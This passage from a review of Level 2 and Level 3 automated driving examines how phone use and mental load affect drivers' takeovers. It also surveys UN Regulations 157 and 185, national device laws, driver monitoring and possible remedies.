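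Long-term studies of everyday driving have had mixed results. As Vasta and Biondi summarise them, Noble and colleagues (2021) followed 19 drivers for up to a year and found no overall increase in visual tasks under Level 2, but more browsing on phones. Dunn and colleagues (2021) recorded visual, manual and mental tasks in two groups of drivers. In the first group, of 30 drivers, visual and manual tasks were more common under Level 2 than in manual driving, and mental tasks were equally common in both. In the second group, of 120, visual and manual tasks were equally common in both, and mental tasks were more common in manual driving.

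Level 3 drivers are allowed to do other things, so their choices could differ. Shi surveyed people who had experienced a hidden-driver car on the Autobahn about which activities they would choose, and she filmed others on a test track. On the track, phone use (apart from calls) and reading took up the most time. Drivers often glanced at the scenery, but this made up only 6 per cent of the time they spent on non-driving activities. About 15 per cent of those surveyed said they would eat or drink, but this took up less than 1 per cent of the time on the track. The popular activities often involve holding something, so having to put it down could delay many everyday takeovers.

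### Drivers choose their moments

Even a film of every driver's hands would not give a simple answer, because people choose when to pick up a phone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover lasts 2 seconds on a quiet road and 3 seconds in traffic, and that a phone adds 1 second in both. Drivers without a phone are in traffic half of the time, but those using one are in traffic only 10 per cent of the time. The averages are then

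phone: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1 seconds

no phone: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 seconds

The phone appears to add 0.6 seconds but really adds 1.0. It can also look worse than it is, if careless drivers use their phones more and would take over badly anyway. Experience is another complication. Vasta and Biondi found two studies in which only drivers used to Level 2 automation did more non-driving tasks when it was on, and those drivers have also had more practice at taking over.

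Comparing each driver's takeovers with and without a phone would remove lasting differences between drivers, but not differences in when they choose to use the phone. Researchers would also have to match the traffic and speed, which would soon leave them with too few urgent events. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, of which 323 involved rapidly closing on a car ahead. If one in ten of those 323 drivers had been holding a phone, there would be only about 32 phone cases to match.

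| Kind of evidence | Device in the hand | Mental load | Urgent takeovers | Who chooses the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden driver on a public road | known | can be set by the task | none staged | researcher |
| Test track | known | can be set by the task | possible at low speed | usually researcher |
| Everyday driving, road camera only | unknown | unknown | rare | driver |
| Everyday driving, cabin camera | visible | mostly unknown | rare | driver |

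A cabin camera can show that a driver is talking, but not how mentally demanding the conversation is. Researchers can measure mental load on the road by, for example, recording heart rate or having drivers respond to a signal every few seconds. Thirteen of the samples in Vasta and Biondi's analysis of mental load came from real roads, but the analysis compares automated with manual driving and does not relate a driver's load to the takeover that followed.

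None of the road and track experiments described here varied mental load and holding a device separately. Dunn and colleagues recorded both kinds of task, but the results Vasta and Biondi give are about how often drivers did them, not how well they took over. Researchers could run the proposed simulator experiment with a phone and a spoken memory task in a hidden-driver car instead. They could test only unhurried takeovers on a motorway, and would need a track and a soft obstacle, such as a balloon car, to test urgent ones.

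## What rules and driver monitoring can detect and limit

Police can see a phone in a driver's hand, and a car can switch off its own screen, but nobody can see how hard a driver is thinking. Laws on what people may do in a self-driving car therefore deal mostly with which objects drivers use and where they look. These laws could prevent many bad takeovers if holding a device is the main cause, but if the main cause is mental load, a driver can obey them all and still take over badly.

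### The United Nations rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main technical rules for Level 3 cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

When the car issues a takeover request, it must suspend films, games and other non-driving activities on its built-in screens. Under the regulation, each country decides what drivers may do, including whether they may hold a phone.

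If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop itself, but it has to wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins stopping, unless something has seriously failed. Until then it must keep driving and avoid any collision it safely can. In many of the simulator experiments, a driver who did nothing for six or seven seconds crashed. In a car that works as the regulation requires, a one-second delay caused by a phone or a distracting thought should matter much less than in those experiments.

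The car can't always see trouble ten seconds ahead. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, its sensors must reach at least 150 metres, which the car covers in

150 ÷ 36.1 = 4.2 seconds

But if it brakes at 5 m/s², the rate the regulation uses for this calculation, it needs only

36.1² ÷ (2 × 5) = 130 metres

to stop. On a dry road, it should therefore be able to stop for a stationary obstacle without the driver's help.

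A driver can still take control too early. After a takeover request, the driver can take over by holding the wheel while the car confirms that they are looking at the road or mirrors, or have their head turned mainly towards the driving task. These checks don't require the other hand to be empty, so someone could pass them while steering with one hand and holding a tablet in the other, as 13 of Wandtner's 30 drivers did. The checks also can't show whether the driver has understood the traffic.

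In June 2026, a UN forum approved a broader set of rules, the first global regulations for automated driving systems, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified countries of one of them, draft Regulation 185, on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the new rules rely more on manufacturers' safety management and monitoring of cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests.

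The new regulation may restrict screens less than Regulation 157 does. In October 2026, four countries and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, proposed that built-in activities should stop when the handover begins (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), which suggests that the text does not already require this. A supplement described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new regulation. Manufacturers could then avoid Regulation 157's screen rule unless the October proposal succeeds.

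### What drivers may hold

*Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles* (Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues, 2020) is TRL's review of 40 papers for Britain's Department for Transport. It found no clear evidence for a list of safe and unsafe tasks. The clearest risk came from hand-held devices, and the researchers wrote that the obvious alternative was for drivers to do all such tasks through the car's built-in screen.

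A ban on holding devices would rule out what many drivers want to do. Kinnear and colleagues describe an experiment by Burnett, Large and Salanitri in which 49 people made a simulated commute on five days and chose their own activities. Eighty per cent used a smartphone at some point, and 25 per cent read a book, magazine or other printed material.

The TRL review covered cars that drove themselves at no more than 60 km/h and warned of significant risks at higher speeds. Regulation 157 has since raised its limit to 130 km/h. In 2022, the British government announced that drivers could watch content on built-in screens while the car drove itself, but that using a hand-held phone would remain illegal.

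German law is less clear. Section 1b of the Road Traffic Act, reprinted in the legal publisher Haufe's *§§ 1*, lets drivers turn away from the traffic and the steering but requires them to stay ready to perceive. This comes close to a rule about mental load, because a driver too absorbed in a call to notice a takeover request would presumably break it. But the section doesn't define how much absorption is too much, and a court would probably consider this only after something had gone wrong.

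A separate German rule forbids drivers to pick up or hold an electronic device in order to use it (Haufe, *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung § 23 Sonstige Pflichten von Fahrzeugführenden*). The rule applies to anyone driving a vehicle, and the Road Traffic Act counts a person using the automation as the driver, so the ban seems to apply while the car drives itself. However, the rule also allows only a short glance at a device, which is hard to reconcile with the right to turn away from the traffic.

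In 2020, Japan changed its Road Traffic Act to let Level 3 drivers use a phone, even a hand-held one, as long as they can take over immediately. California's Vehicle Code forbids holding and using a phone while driving, so the ban applies at Level 3 only if someone whose car is driving itself counts as driving.

| Rules | Held and built-in devices | Must built-in screens stop at a takeover request? | Mental load |
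|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | covers built-in screens, leaves the rest to each country | yes | no limit |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | proposed screen rule covers built-in activities only | apparently not, but proposed | checks gaze and contact with the wheel |
| Germany | ban on holding seems to apply | yes, under Regulation 157 | driver must stay ready to perceive |
| Britain | built-in screens allowed, held phones banned | yes, under Regulation 157 | no specific limit |
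| Japan | both allowed | yes, under Regulation 157 | driver must be able to take over immediately |
| California | ban on using a held phone | no UN requirement | no specific limit |

Hands-free calls are legal in all four places. Even the October proposal would let drivers continue them during a takeover, because it exempts activities allowed in manual driving, such as listening to music.

### What a camera can see

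While a Level 3 car drives itself, Regulation 157 requires it to check that the driver is available. The car must detect at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, and it must issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds. This should catch a driver who has fallen asleep or collapsed. A driver absorbed in a film on a held tablet or an argument on the phone still blinks and moves, so either could pass the check. A camera could be trained to recognise the tablet, but the regulation doesn't list an object in the hand among its examples.

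Monitoring at Level 2 focuses on the driver's eyes. Another new UN regulation covers systems that warn drivers who look away from the driving task for too long. The vote for it was 35 to 0, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). The regulation builds on EU rules, published by the Council of the European Union, that require the car to determine when the driver's "visual attention is not directed towards the driving tasks".

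ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* criticises the latest Level 2 rules for relying mainly on drivers being "visually engaged". The evidence on mental load supports this criticism. In Goodridge and colleagues' experiment, drivers doing a memory task looked more at the middle of the road, so a system that only checks whether drivers are looking at the road could rate them as more attentive than drivers checking their mirrors.

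A monitor could instead detect a gaze that hardly moves. But a driver may also stare ahead because the road is straight and empty, or because the car in front is behaving oddly. Checking whether the driver has looked in the right places may work better. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal to divide the view relevant to driving into zones, including the mirrors, side windows and windscreen, and to let the situation determine whether one zone is enough. Before a lane change, the car could then wait for the driver to look in the mirror, though this would not prove that the driver had noticed an approaching van.

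### From a heartbeat to a forecast

Since cameras reveal little about mental load, researchers have also tried to estimate it from bodily signals. The broadest evidence for self-driving cars comes from *Assessing the physiological effect of non-driving-related task performance and task modality* (Coyne, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 32 studies. Non-driving tasks raised drivers' heart rate and skin conductance, which increases with sweating, and made the intervals between heartbeats more even. Coyne and colleagues interpret all three changes as signs of arousal.

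However, the evidence was mixed on whether visual and manual tasks affected these signals. A faster pulse may therefore show that a driver is busy without showing whether the task occupies the eyes, the hands or the mind. The same signals also change with stress, so a car might misclassify a driver's worry about being late as a demanding phone call. Pupils also change with the light.

Forecasting a takeover from mental load requires both an accurate measure of load and evidence that load predicts how the driver takes over. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, tested both in 812 simulated takeovers by 42 drivers. The tasks and situations match those of the earlier experiment with counting and spoken directions, so this is probably a second analysis of the same drivers. The researchers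 measured heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements during the two minutes before each takeover request. The drivers then rated their mental load and trust in the automation.

None of the bodily signals or eye movements directly predicted takeover time or quality. They were connected to it only through the ratings, and weakly. Drivers whose eyes were more active rated both their load and their trust higher, and both ratings went with slower takeovers. Multiplying the strengths of the links along each route and adding the two routes gives

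(0.08 × 0.202) + (0.29 × 0.137) = 0.056

These figures are in standard deviations. If takeover times had a standard deviation of one second, a driver whose eye activity was one standard deviation above average would take over 0.056 seconds later than a driver with average eye activity. This was the strongest of the indirect effects, and about 70 per cent of it came through trust. A monitor that used eye activity to predict late takeovers would mostly be measuring how much drivers trusted the car.

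The link between rated load and takeover time, 0.202, is stronger but still of little use for judging one driver. Suppose a car predicted a slower takeover than average whenever a driver's rated load was above average. If both measures follow a bell curve and 0.202 is treated as a simple correlation, the prediction would be right about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A prediction based on eye activity instead would be right about 52 per cent of the time. Rated load had no significant link with takeover quality.

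These drivers had ten seconds to take over and did only spoken tasks, so signals might predict more in an emergency. Other researchers have had more success with programs that learn from many signals at once. Wang and colleagues report that Du and colleagues reliably predicted takeover performance from heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements, and that Zhu and colleagues predicted takeover quality from eye movements, head movements and brain signals. Wang and colleagues suspect that such programs are really estimating drivers' states of mind, and that adding information about the traffic would improve them. The improvement seems likely, since the situation affects takeovers much more than the task does.

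A fairly accurate forecast could still annoy drivers, because bad takeovers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 takeovers go badly. A monitor that catches 70 per cent of them, and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others, would give

35 correct alarms + 190 false alarms = 225 alarms

Only about one alarm in six would come before a bad takeover. Drivers might accept that many false alarms if each one only makes the car ask for a takeover a little sooner, but probably not if it ends their phone call.

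### Comparing the remedies

The simplest way to reduce physical demand is to mount the screen. Zeeb and colleagues' 2017 comparison of held and mounted tablets shows roughly what a ban on holding devices might achieve if everyone obeyed it. It doesn't show how many drivers would obey, or whether some would hold the phone lower, where cameras and police are less likely to see it.

A lockout is easier to enforce on built-in screens, but in Wandtner's experiment it did not make drivers brake sooner. None of these experiments tested the equivalent for mental load, pausing a hands-free call when the takeover request sounds. A car that plays the call through its own speakers could do this. The pause would help if a conversation does harm mainly by continuing into the takeover, but much less if the driver keeps thinking about it afterwards.

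Longer warnings are the usual suggestion for mental load, but they also help a driver who has to put something down. Experiments such as Du and colleagues' give good evidence that more time makes takeovers safer, but none shows that drivers under mental load benefit most. Cars can give long warnings of motorway exits and known roadworks, but not of a crash just beyond a hilltop.

If mental load does most harm in complex traffic, another option is to limit automation there. Regulation 157 already keeps these systems away from pedestrians and cyclists, but not from dense motorway traffic. Under a stricter limit, a car that handed over control whenever traffic became heavy would create the complex takeovers the limit was meant to prevent. To avoid this, it would have to hand over earlier, while the road was still quiet, but a driver on a demanding call would then drive manually through the heavy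 traffic while still talking.

| Remedy | Main target | Tested in these experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted instead of held screen | holding | yes: hands sooner, smaller gain in braking |
| Lockout of the screen | operating and looking | yes: hands sooner, braking no sooner |
| Pausing a hands-free call | mental load | no |
| Longer warning | both | yes: safer takeovers, no special benefit shown under load |
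| Less automation in complex traffic | mental load | no |
| Warning adjusted to bodily signals | mental load | no, only the forecasts |
| Gradual handover | both | no |

The gradual handover in the last row is among the October proposals for the new UN regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the car would reduce its control bit by bit as the driver takes over, and could take full control again if the driving became unsafe. It would stop the handover if the driver was not suitably engaged when the time ran out. The system would not need to detect whether a weak turn of the wheel came from a tablet in the other hand or a conversation still on the driver's mind. But it would have to assess the driver's steering correctly in the same situations that had triggered the takeover request.
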